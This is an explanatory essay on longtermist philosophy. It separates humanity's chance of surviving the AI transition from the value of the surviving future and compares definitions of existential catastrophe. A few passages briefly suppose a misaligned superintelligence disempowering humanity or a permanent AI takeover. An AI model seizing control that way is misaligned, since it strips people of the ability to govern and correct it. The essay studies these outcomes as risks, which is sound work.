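# Survival and the quality of the future: why the long-term trajectory after advanced AI matters even if catastrophe is avoided

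## What is the difference between surviving the transition and ending up somewhere good?

The long-term trajectory of a civilisation is how the things that matter in it develop over the rest of its history, including how rich and happy people are, what they know, and how well life goes overall. Much of the argument about advanced AI is about whether humanity will survive its arrival. A smaller literature, rooted in moral philosophy, is about how good the future would be if humanity does survive. Extinction would settle both questions, which is probably why people treat them as one. But they are different questions, because humanity could survive in more than one way, and some of the resulting futures could be better than others.

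Consider three possible worlds a few centuries after AI has overtaken people at nearly everything. In the first, a catastrophe during the transition killed everyone. The second is a permanent tyranny, run by a small group that took control of the AI systems early. People there have plenty of food and superb entertainment, but they can't replace their rulers, publish what the rulers dislike, or leave for a place with other rules. In the third, people are just as healthy and rich, and they also govern themselves, argue, make discoveries, and correct what they come to see as wrong.

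A forecast of survival gives the chance that people will still exist, whether under tyranny or in a thriving world. Someone who puts that chance at 90 per cent has not said how likely each outcome is.

Well-known forecasts of AI risk estimate the chance of survival but not how good the future would be for survivors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard, asked an adapted version of the question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent. The two groups therefore disagree greatly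 about survival. It is also unclear whether respondents should count a comfortable tyranny with human rulers as disempowerment, because nearly everyone would lose power but the species as a whole arguably would not.

The 2023 survey also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that outdo people at every task) would be for humans. The worst category was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, somewhat fewer than gave that much to extinction or disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* takes the similar results as a hint that most of the probability given to "extremely bad" reflects extinction or disempowerment rather than milder disasters. Respondents may think lasting dystopias are unlikely, or the example in brackets may have influenced their answers.

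### Survival and value given survival

The transition is the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed people at most of the tasks that shape the world. In the narrow sense, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI during that period, and survival means getting through without one. Many writers use the term more broadly, for any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Under the narrow definition, a comfortable tyranny counts as survival, and its faults have to be counted in a separate measure of the future's quality.

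Expected value brings the two figures together. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With only two branches, survival and catastrophe, and with the value of catastrophe set at zero, the sum shrinks to a single product:

expected value = probability of survival × value given survival

Value given survival is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids catastrophe. It is an average over many possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is.

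Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best future humanity could feasibly reach scores 100 and extinction scores 0. The chance of survival is 80 per cent. If humanity survives, the comfortable tyranny, worth 5, and the thriving world, worth 65, are equally likely. The expected value given survival is then 35, and the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 35 = 28. If a few bad decisions raise the chance of the tyranny, given survival, from 50 to 75 per cent, the expected value given survival drops to 20 and the expected value of the future drops to 16. That is a loss of more than two fifths, with the chance of survival unchanged.

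In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the same two factors Surviving and Flourishing. He guesses that the chance of survival is above 80 per cent and that the future, if we survive, will be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value is 8 out of 100, and the failure to flourish is a problem 36 times larger in scale than the risk of not surviving. The technical supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), defines Surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. A nearly worthless dystopia therefore counts as a failure to survive, which it would not in the narrow sense used above.

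Assigning catastrophe a value of zero is a simplification. An AI that had taken control might build something valuable or something horrible, and then catastrophe would also affect the expected value of the future. The value of survival can also be negative if the future contains enough suffering, in which case a higher chance of survival makes the expected value worse. Forethought places risks of astronomical suffering under Flourishing because they concern what kind of future people get, which the probability of survival doesn't measure.

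### What a trajectory is

Value given survival is a single number summarizing a history that could run for millions of years. The usual word for how that history unfolds is "trajectory", which comes from Beckstead's doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The dissertation defines the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold. It may help to think of it as a set of graphs over time, one each for wealth, happiness, technology, science, culture, and how well things are going all things considered.

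If we graph human wealth, happiness and knowledge over time, extinction ends every line at the same date. A comfortable tyranny is harder to graph. Wealth rises and stays high, and happiness may do the same, but knowledge stops growing wherever inquiry would threaten the rulers. The line for how well things are going overall depends on how much freedom and discovery count relative to comfort, so people who agree about every other line could still disagree about that one.

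The phrase "the trajectory" also suggests a single fixed course. Beckstead concedes in a footnote that, if the future is not deterministic enough, it would be more accurate to speak of a probability distribution over possible trajectories, but he keeps the shorter term for convenience. The philosopher Toby Ord simplifies differently in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He uses a single graph, which shows the value of humanity at each moment, and treats the area under the curve as the total value of the future. In this model, value given survival is the expected area if the curve does not end during the transition.

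Beckstead introduced the idea of trajectory changes to distinguish between the effects of good deeds. Curing a child's blindness has the proximate benefit of improving the child's life. It may also speed up development a little, because the child's country grows slightly faster and the world follows the same path sooner. A trajectory change alters the path itself. Someone else would have invented the light bulb later if Edison had not, so his invention mostly sped up development. The United States Constitution was a trajectory change, because its framers could easily have written a different document and the one they wrote is now hard to alter.

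Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. Later writers often use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reserves it for changes that improve the long-term future by some means other than preventing existential catastrophe. This report uses the narrower sense from here on because it makes the two kinds of work easier to compare.

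### Safe but poor, risky but good

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a lower risk of extinction comes with a poorer future. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later date.

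If the future without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 95 = 95. Accepting is therefore worse, even though it guarantees survival against this threat. The example shows that one decision can raise the chance of survival while lowering expected value. It isn't a general argument against world government, because the numbers are stipulated and more dangerous weapons would reverse the result. At a 10 per cent risk of extinction, accepting would have the higher expected value, 95 against 90.

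Exaggerated numbers can illustrate the opposite combination, a lower chance of survival but a better future. Suppose a society refuses sweeping surveillance powers despite grave danger, and its chance of survival is only 60 per cent. If it survives, it will be free, varied and able to learn from its mistakes, and its future will be worth 70. The expected value is 42. A rival plan puts everyone under the comfortable tyranny, which raises the chance of survival to 99 per cent but leads to a future worth 5, so its expected value is just under 5. Ranking the plans by survival alone would favour the second, despite its much lower expected value.

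Many people would still choose the tyranny for their children's sake, and calculating expected value over the whole future does not show that they are wrong. Forethought grants that obligations to people alive today are a separate consideration, and that they generally favour work on survival.

An online model of the AI transition uses the term "safe dystopia" for survival followed by a bad long-term future. Its page on *Ultimate Outcomes* first describes survival and trajectory as "genuinely orthogonal" and later as "partially independent". The second description is right, because the two can vary separately but share some causes. The clearest example is a hurried or badly governed transition. Hurrying leaves developers less time to check whether they can control their systems, and leaves everyone else less time to settle who will hold power over those systems, or how to treat digital minds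 if there are any.

Some remedies therefore work on both factors. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists a general slowing of the intelligence explosion, the feared period of rapid gains as AI improves AI, among the ways to stop events from forcing civilisation onto one path too early. People who worry only about extinction often want this slowdown too. But a shared cause does not always move both factors in the same direction, as the world-government case shows.

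Survival and the quality of the future also share causes, which complicates the formula. Forethought argues that if someone has only just averted extinction, we should expect less of the future that follows, because worlds that come so close to extinction tend to be ones that coordinate badly, lack good direction or remain fragile over the long term.

In the earlier example, the chance of survival was 80 per cent and a surviving future was worth 35 on average. A project that raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points adds 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 points of expected value if the futures it saves are as good as that average. But those futures came close to disaster, and if they are worth 20 on average, the project adds 1 point. Nobody knows how large this discount is, and a narrow escape might frighten a civilisation into better habits. Still, it is unsafe to assume that rescued futures are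 as good as the average.

### How the question developed

The modern discussion starts from extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He supposes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believes the difference between the two wars is much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the planet should be able to support life for another billion years, so killing the last 1 per cent of people may prevent nearly all of civilised history. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calculates that if a billion people lived at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of normal length.

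The comparison depends on the assumption that the rest of history would be worth having. Parfit names two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. Others care more about what the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the ideal goods, and would mourn the loss of the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. These groups could disagree about the comfortable tyranny. A utilitarian may rate it quite highly if its subjects really are happy, but for believers in the ideal goods, halting moral progress would remove much of the reason for surviving.

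Under the formula, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.9 points if the value given survival is 90, and 0.1 if it is 10. Even someone who works only on preventing extinction therefore needs a view about the quality of the future to know how much the work achieves.

The literature began with Parfit's concern about extinction and gradually widened. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined existential risk to include the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential as well as its annihilation, and his 2013 paper sorted such risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) replied that Bostrom's reasoning shows how much the far future matters, but not that preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021),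 by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, treated the work of both as precedent for a broader thesis about the moral importance of the far future. Ord then modelled humanity's trajectory as a curve and its value as the area under that curve, and MacAskill's 2025 series focused on how good the future will be if we survive. In January 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk* argued that even people who take the long view should not treat preventing existential catastrophe as their sole priority. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) complained that almost no one had articulated a positive vision of what should come after superintelligence, even though many of the biggest companies were racing to build it.

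## Is a permanent dystopia itself an existential catastrophe?

A permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe under the most widely cited definition, Bostrom's, which covers both early extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A tyranny that never ends, in a future worth a twentieth of what it could have been, fits the second part. This makes it harder to treat survival and the quality of the future as separate outcomes. If every terrible future is already an existential catastrophe, people who work on preventing existential catastrophe already work on the quality of the future, and it isn't obvious what work remains for others.

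Whether a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe depends on how bad a future has to be to count as one. Writers disagree about that threshold, even when they agree about extinction.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. Technological maturity means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

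Human extinction, as Bostrom defines it, means dying out before reaching technological maturity. "Humanity" here covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would still count. Bostrom counts a civilisation as an existential success if it fulfils much of its potential and dies out only when the universe can no longer support it.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It may lose much of its present economy and technology and never rebuild them (unrecovered collapse), level off far below maturity (plateauing), or collapse and rebuild endlessly (recurrent collapse). Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse would need a peculiar cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, too weak to kill everyone, and able to return each time people rebuilt, whatever they had learned from the last collapse.

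In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In one subclass, unconsummated realisation, people have the technology but fail to put it to good use. Machines that feel nothing might replace conscious beings, leaving a rich and capable world with nobody to enjoy it. Or there might be a vast number of minds, all far less happy than they could have been. The other subclass, ephemeral realisation, begins well but can't last. Humanity might split into rival factions that waste the future's resources competing for them.

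Subsequent ruination happens when a civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently. Bostrom includes it for completeness. He thinks all we can do about it now is reach maturity in the best possible condition.

The comfortable tyranny could belong to more than one of these classes. If the rulers' ban on threatening inquiry holds technology well below the maximum, the tyranny is a case of permanent stagnation. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. If the rulers let technology advance to maturity, the tyranny could instead be a flawed realisation, depending on how bad it is.

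### What "dismally" and "irremediably" mean

A future is dismally flawed, in Bostrom's sense, if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realised. People in such a future might still be healthier, richer and happier than anyone alive today, because the comparison is with what was possible.

"Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later. This condition is demanding because Bostrom is considering enormous stretches of time. He estimates that a civilisation starting from a single planet would need billions of years to reach 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually command, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief". A tyranny that ruled for ten thousand years and then gave way to a thriving world would be one of the worst things ever to happen, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

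To identify extinction or permanent stagnation, an observer must answer hard but factual questions about whether intelligent life still exists and how far its technology will ever advance. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination also requires a judgement about value. Two observers could agree about how happy the tyranny's subjects are, what they may read and how long the regime will last, but still disagree about whether their world keeps 5 or 60 per cent of the possible value.

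Bostrom accepts that whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on one's values, and he compares existential risk to the concept of democracy. Anyone can see that a black hole isn't a democracy, but some cases can't be classified without taking a stand on a question of value. But he thinks some futures are easy to judge. Nearly everyone would agree that something had gone dismally wrong if a small population scraped a miserable living from a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused.

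A different drawback of the factual classes is that they can include outcomes that aren't bad. A civilisation that permanently gave up advanced technology would count as a case of permanent stagnation even if its people were content and lived well. Bostrom says the definition of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, although he expects most of them to be bad.

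### Dystopias that people want

Bostrom's classes leave out what the inhabitants of a dystopia think of it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and divides unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them.

Some dystopias persist even though almost nobody wants them, because the structure of society gives each person or group reason to carry on as before, and they can't coordinate a change. Others exist because a small group wants them and forces them on everyone else, as in the comfortable tyranny. In a third kind, people want the dystopia because they are mistaken about what is good. For example, they might never recognise a grave injustice on which their society depends.

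A dystopia that people want is the hardest kind to identify. An outsider can criticize an enforced dystopia by pointing out that its subjects would condemn it if they could speak freely. If the whole population is content, the outsider has to claim to know better than they do what their lives are missing. Many people will find that claim arrogant, but it would also be odd to say that a population can't be wrong about this. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie who grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best available but was in fact dismally flawed.

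### Catastrophe as lost expected value

Requiring the loss to be permanent also creates a problem. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes two totalitarian regimes. One uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. A definition based on extinction would date the catastrophe to the eruption, although the regime had already done most of the damage by then. Bostrom's definition correctly dates it to the regime's takeover.

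The other regime leaves a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether its takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If it doesn't, the term leaves out something we have the same reasons to avoid. If it does and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss has turned out to be temporary.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, a slight chance of escaping a dystopia makes little difference to whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. In the invented scores used earlier, the tyranny is worth 5 and the thriving world is worth 65. If the expected value of the future is 35 just before the takeover, and there is a 1 per cent chance of quickly escaping to the thriving world afterwards, the takeover reduces the expected value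 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 65 = 5.6, a loss of 84 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the later loss of the last hope of escape as a second existential catastrophe. But that loss is large enough to qualify only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. In the example above, it would reduce the expected value from 5.6 to 5, or by about a tenth.

The same approach applies to very good events. If the people under the tyranny escape, the expected value rises from 5.6 to 65. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". They suggest that the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe. But some futures fall short because a good event never happens. A civilisation that slowly settles for less could lose a great deal without meeting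 the definition, because no single event makes its expected value collapse.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that where definitions refer to humanity's "potential", this should be understood as expected value. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow destroys none of it. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best course open to it. But dictatorships are frightening because we don't expect humanity to follow that course under them, so this reading also excludes cases that should count as existential catastrophes. Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to talk about expected value directly.

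Expected value depends on probabilities, which depend on what people know. Greaves illustrates the problem with a dictatorship that has used powerful AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they later discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value will collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over.

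Greaves therefore distinguishes between two ways of revising probabilities. The first is to consider what to expect on learning that an event has happened. The discovery then looks catastrophic because it is evidence that the dictatorship is permanent. The second, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging and Greaves prefers, is to consider what the event itself would cause. On this approach, the discovery isn't a catastrophe, because finding out about the dictatorship doesn't make it more permanent.

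Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The word "permanent" excludes a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all their lives, and dies, after which history returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as that from extinction, but the rest of the future would be unaffected.

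### How much value has to be lost?

We can compare four hypothetical permanent futures, worth 0, 5, 40 and 80 per cent of the best feasible one. In all four, people survive, reach technological maturity and keep control of their AI systems. The 5 per cent future is the comfortable tyranny. The 40 per cent future might be free and rich but waste most of its opportunities, and the 80 per cent future is a thriving world with some lasting fault. Which of these futures are existential catastrophes?

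None of these futures is an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense. Under Bostrom's definition, the futures worth 0 and 5 are flawed realisations and the future worth 80 is not. The future worth 40 is borderline, because two fifths may or may not count as "a small part".

Ord's account leaves the same gap. He deliberately keeps the threshold vague in *The Precipice*, but in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The future worth 40 meets only the first half of this description, because the greater part of humanity's potential is gone but what remains is not very little.

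Under a definition based on lost expected value, whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what a person expected beforehand. Greaves suggests 90 per cent as the threshold for a "large fraction" and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The table applies both thresholds to three prior expectations: 8, which follows from MacAskill's rough guesses about survival and flourishing; 28, from the invented example in the previous section; and an optimistic 90. Extinction scores 0.

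| Definition | Worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 40 | Worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sense | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Ord | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Greaves, if we expected 8 | Yes | No (38% lost) | No (gain) | No (gain) |
| Greaves, if we expected 28 | Yes | Only at the 50% threshold (82% lost) | No (gain) | No (gain) |
| Greaves, if we expected 90 | Yes | Yes (94% lost) | Only at the 50% threshold (56% lost) | No (11% lost) |

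Under this definition, someone who expected 8 can't call the comfortable tyranny an existential catastrophe, because it is only slightly worse than what they expected. An optimist has to call it one, even if the two agree about every detail of life under the regime. The definition is reasonable for measuring how much damage an event does, but it is a poor way to sort futures into good and bad, because the more pessimistic people are, the worse a dystopia has to be before it counts as an existential catastrophe.

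Comparing each future with the best feasible one avoids that problem but needs a fixed threshold, and any threshold will treat some similar futures differently. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and the threshold is 10. Raising the value of the future from 9 to 11 then prevents an existential catastrophe, but raising it from 40 to 80 does not. This matters for anyone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Losses too small to count as existential catastrophes can still be large. A future worth 80 falls 20 points short of the best feasible one, which equals the expected loss from a one-in-five risk of extinction when the future would otherwise be worth 100.

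### Where to draw the line

The broad sense is valuable because it keeps people from treating survival as enough. A permanent dystopia could be about as bad as extinction, or worse, and a term that covers both helps people consider them together. The broad sense may also appeal to people who don't think extinction would be so bad. Greaves points out that some views of population ethics give little weight to the loss of future people, but that people who hold them are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

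The main drawback of the broad sense of "existential catastrophe" is that forecasts using it mix a prediction with a moral judgement. In the previous section's example, the chance of survival was 80 per cent, and half of the surviving futures were comfortable tyrannies. A forecaster who uses the narrow sense puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20 per cent. One who uses the broad sense and regards the tyranny as dismally flawed puts it at 60 per cent. They expect the same things to happen, but anyone who saw only their forecasts would think they disagreed profoundly.

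Writers who use the broad sense of existential risk can still cite estimates that cover only extinction. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom describes estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical, but the two figures he cites in a footnote are for human extinction alone. One is the median estimate of 19 per cent from an informal poll of experts. The other is 9.5 per cent, derived from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Total existential risk must be higher than extinction risk unless the chance of a permanent dystopia or collapse is negligible.

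ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, acknowledges that existential risk includes dystopian scenarios but uses the term only for scenarios that involve extinction. Kattan (2022), in *Extinction risks and resilience*, proposes separating extinction risks more clearly from other existential risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object on more political grounds, arguing that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions that most of humanity may not share. They would separate the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. Their objection applies especially to dystopias that people want, because a small group of researchers would be overruling the inhabitants.

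The broad sense may also confuse people outside the field. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call "existential risk" jargon and recommend "extinction risk" wherever that will do. Lawmakers who want to use "existential risk" need to know how most people understand it. The Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal researchers, included that question in its work for 2022, in Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter's paper *The ordinary meaning of existential risk*.

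In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students, to judge catastrophe scenarios. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction. Contrary to Parfit's view, they did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover, but they did when it meant losing a utopian future. This suggests that people's view of survival depends partly on what kind of future they think would follow. The study compared extinction with near-extinction, not with a lasting dystopia, so it doesn't show whether people would call a dystopia an existential catastrophe.

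Another option is to estimate how good each future would be without classifying some as existential catastrophes. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the standard vocabulary has turned rules of thumb into fixed assumptions and steered people away from expected-value analysis. Bostrom concedes, in a remark quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures span a wide range and vary continuously in quality. If so, the size of a gain or loss in quality matters, whether or not it crosses a threshold.

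A continuous scale is the most accurate option in principle, but it is hard to use. Forecasters can't check whether the future is worth 35 or 45 the way they could, in principle, check whether humanity had gone extinct by a certain date. People with different values would also score the same future differently, even if they agreed about all the facts. A single score can also hide what has gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints because biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and meaningful human agency may not fit on one scale. Under the comfortable tyranny, people survive and civilisation keeps its capacities, but nearly everyone loses meaningful agency. After an unrecovered collapse, people might keep their lives and their freedom but lose most of civilisation's capacities.

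The narrow sense gives forecasters something more definite to predict, and it leaves the moral argument to a separate estimate of value given survival. But it has awkward consequences. A nuclear war that left a few million subsistence farmers and no prospect of recovery would count as survival. So would the worst tyranny imaginable, as long as its rulers were human. A permanent AI takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even if the AI ruled so well that the future was worth 80.

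The boundary of the narrow sense can also be unclear. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity but conserves our species, much as people conserve giant pandas. That is clearly a loss of control. It is less clear whether the term covers a dictator who relies on AI systems for every decision and could no longer overrule them, or a society that willingly hands over power and can't take it back. These questions are difficult, but they are mostly about who holds power and whether anyone can reclaim it, so it is possible to make progress on them without first deciding what makes a future good.

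The narrow sense also suits the formula for expected value. Suppose a project reduces the tyranny's share of surviving futures from 50 to 40 per cent and has no effect on extinction or control of AI. In the narrow sense, the chance of survival stays at 80 per cent and the value given survival rises from 35 to 41, so the expected value of the future rises from 28 to 32.8. In the broad sense, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe rises from 40 to 48 per cent, and the value of the future if we avoid it stays at 65. The gain is still 4.8 points, but only if we also count the 5 points that each tyranny is worth.

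The project does the same amount of good under either definition. But under the broad definition, the project looks like one more way of preventing catastrophe, and a future without catastrophe looks highly valuable because dystopias already count as catastrophes. The narrow definition makes it easier to see that the project improved the future without making survival more likely. From here on, "existential catastrophe" therefore keeps its narrow definition unless marked "broad", and a permanent dystopia under human rulers counts as survival with a low value.

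## Why speak of a trajectory and not of a steady state?

A steady state is a condition that stays roughly the same once a society reaches it. A permanent dystopia is a steady state, and so are many imagined utopias, in which nothing important is left to change. These examples can make it seem enough to describe any surviving future by where people end up and how good it is there.

But "how good it is" could mean either the level a society has reached at some date or the value of its whole later history. The scores in the earlier examples, such as 5 for the comfortable tyranny and 65 for the thriving world, are meant to cover whole histories. Scoring a society at one date gives the same answer only if its level stays constant, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will.

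### Will civilisation ever settle down?

A steady state can describe the long-term future only if civilisation reaches one. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) try to map the alternatives in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. Like Bostrom, they include descendants who no longer belong to our species.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" sorts the possible paths into four classes. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it serious harm. In a technological transformation trajectory, breakthroughs such as advanced AI, biotechnology or atom-by-atom manufacturing put it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth. These classes overlap, because a breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or help people settle other planets.

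The status quo trajectory is the closest of the four to a steady state, and Baum and colleagues think it is unlikely to last. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable in somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion years, and the record of past mass extinctions suggests that a civilisation like ours would not last even that long. Agriculture and industry have already transformed human life, and technology is changing fast enough that another transformation may come fairly soon. They admit that they may be underestimating how durable the present order is, but they think people living inside a civilisation can overestimate its durability at least as easily.

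If the status quo continues, that could mean that conditions stay the same, that they keep changing in the same direction, or that the rate of change keeps changing in the same way, as with world population, which is growing more and more slowly. A society whose wealth doubles every generation has a steady growth rate but not a steady level of wealth, so anyone who predicts a steady state has to specify what will be steady.

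Baum and colleagues also sketch what might follow a transformation or expansion into space. Growth might continue indefinitely, stop at a maximum size, stop at a particular date, or end in a crash. Civilisation might also rise and fall repeatedly, or split into populations that follow different paths. Not all of these futures level off. A civilisation that starts late eventually catches up if growth stops at a maximum size, but in the other three growth scenarios the delay causes a lasting loss.

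The main weakness of this classification for judging the quality of the future is that it mostly sorts civilisations by size. A comfortable tyranny would fall into the same class as a thriving world with the same mature technology. The paper acknowledges that which attributes to track depends partly on one's ethics, and that a trajectory could even have negative value, for example if a small group used powerful technology to enslave everyone else.

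### Value adds up over time

Suppose two worlds both stand at level 10 in the same year, where the level is the amount of value a world produces per year. After that, one grows by 1 per cent a year and the other declines by 1 per cent a year, both continuously. A year later they stand at about 10.1 and 9.9, and an observer might not notice any difference. To find how much value each produces over 500 years, we add up its levels over the whole period:

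growing world: 10 × (e^5 − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 147,000

declining world: 10 × (1 − e^−5) / 0.01 ≈ 990

constant world: 10 × 500 = 5,000

The growing world produces about 148 times as much value as the declining one. It produces nearly two thirds of its total in the last century, while the declining world produces the same share of its own total in the first.

The example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast. The growing world ends at 148 times its starting level, and Ord doubts that intrinsic value can keep growing exponentially over very long periods, even though economies have done so for a few centuries. The result also depends on counting value equally whenever it occurs. If we discounted future value by 1 per cent a year, the growing world would be worth 5,000 and the declining one about 500. Ord rejects this discounting. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people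 can invest it and it is worth less to the rich, but those reasons don't apply to value itself.

A snapshot taken after a catastrophe can be just as misleading. Two groups of survivors might have the same population and standard of living, but one might rebuild industry within a few centuries while the other never does. Baum and colleagues think survivors would probably keep or recover agriculture, partly because they would inherit productive crops and know that farming works. They are much less sure about industry, because it arose independently only once, in Britain, and people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores, though survivors could mine the ruins of cities for metal. Baum and colleagues give recovery and permanent loss of industry roughly comparable chances, but the evidence is so thin that these estimates are little more than guesses.

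### The rocket

A society can also be in a state that it could maintain for a long time but that leads nowhere good. Bostrom explains this with a rocket. On the launch pad, a rocket is in a fairly sustainable state, because it could stand there for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it. In space it is also in a sustainable state, because it can drift almost indefinitely. In mid-air its state is unsustainable, because it is burning fuel and will soon run out.

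The pilot of a rocket in flight could make its state more sustainable by cutting the thrust until it only just hovered. The rocket would stay in one place for longer, but it would still crash when the fuel ran out. Burning fuel faster to escape Earth's gravity would be better, even though it is less sustainable in the short run. Bostrom thinks humanity is also in a transitional state and should look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. Such a trajectory has a high chance of reaching technological maturity without an existential catastrophe in the broad sense.

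A regime that froze technology to keep everyone safe might resemble the hovering rocket. People could feel secure for thousands of years, but they would not develop the means to leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable.

Bostrom doesn't conclude from the analogy that humanity should go as fast as possible. Engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but nobody knows how to minimise existential risk. He thinks humanity ultimately needs more technology, more insight and better global coordination, but that acquiring them in the wrong order could be fatal. For example, someone might discover a cheap and devastating weapon before governments could control it. A society that slowed its technology while it improved its institutions could therefore be on a better trajectory than a richer society that raced ahead.

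A state can also be valuable mainly because of where it leads. This is the idea behind viatopia, MacAskill's word for a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

### Most resources may be used late

Early conditions are an even poorer guide to the total if a civilisation uses most of its resources late in its history. How much a civilisation can produce depends on its resources as well as its technology. When it first reaches technological maturity, it may have only one planet and part of the surrounding solar system, and it cannot expand faster than light to reach more resources.

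Bostrom infers that how efficiently a civilisation uses its resources long after maturity matters much more than how much it produces just after reaching it. If it wastes a fifth of everything forever, the loss eventually far exceeds anything it gained from a prosperous start. He suggests that a temporary dip in welfare might be well worth accepting if it made long-run resource use slightly more efficient.

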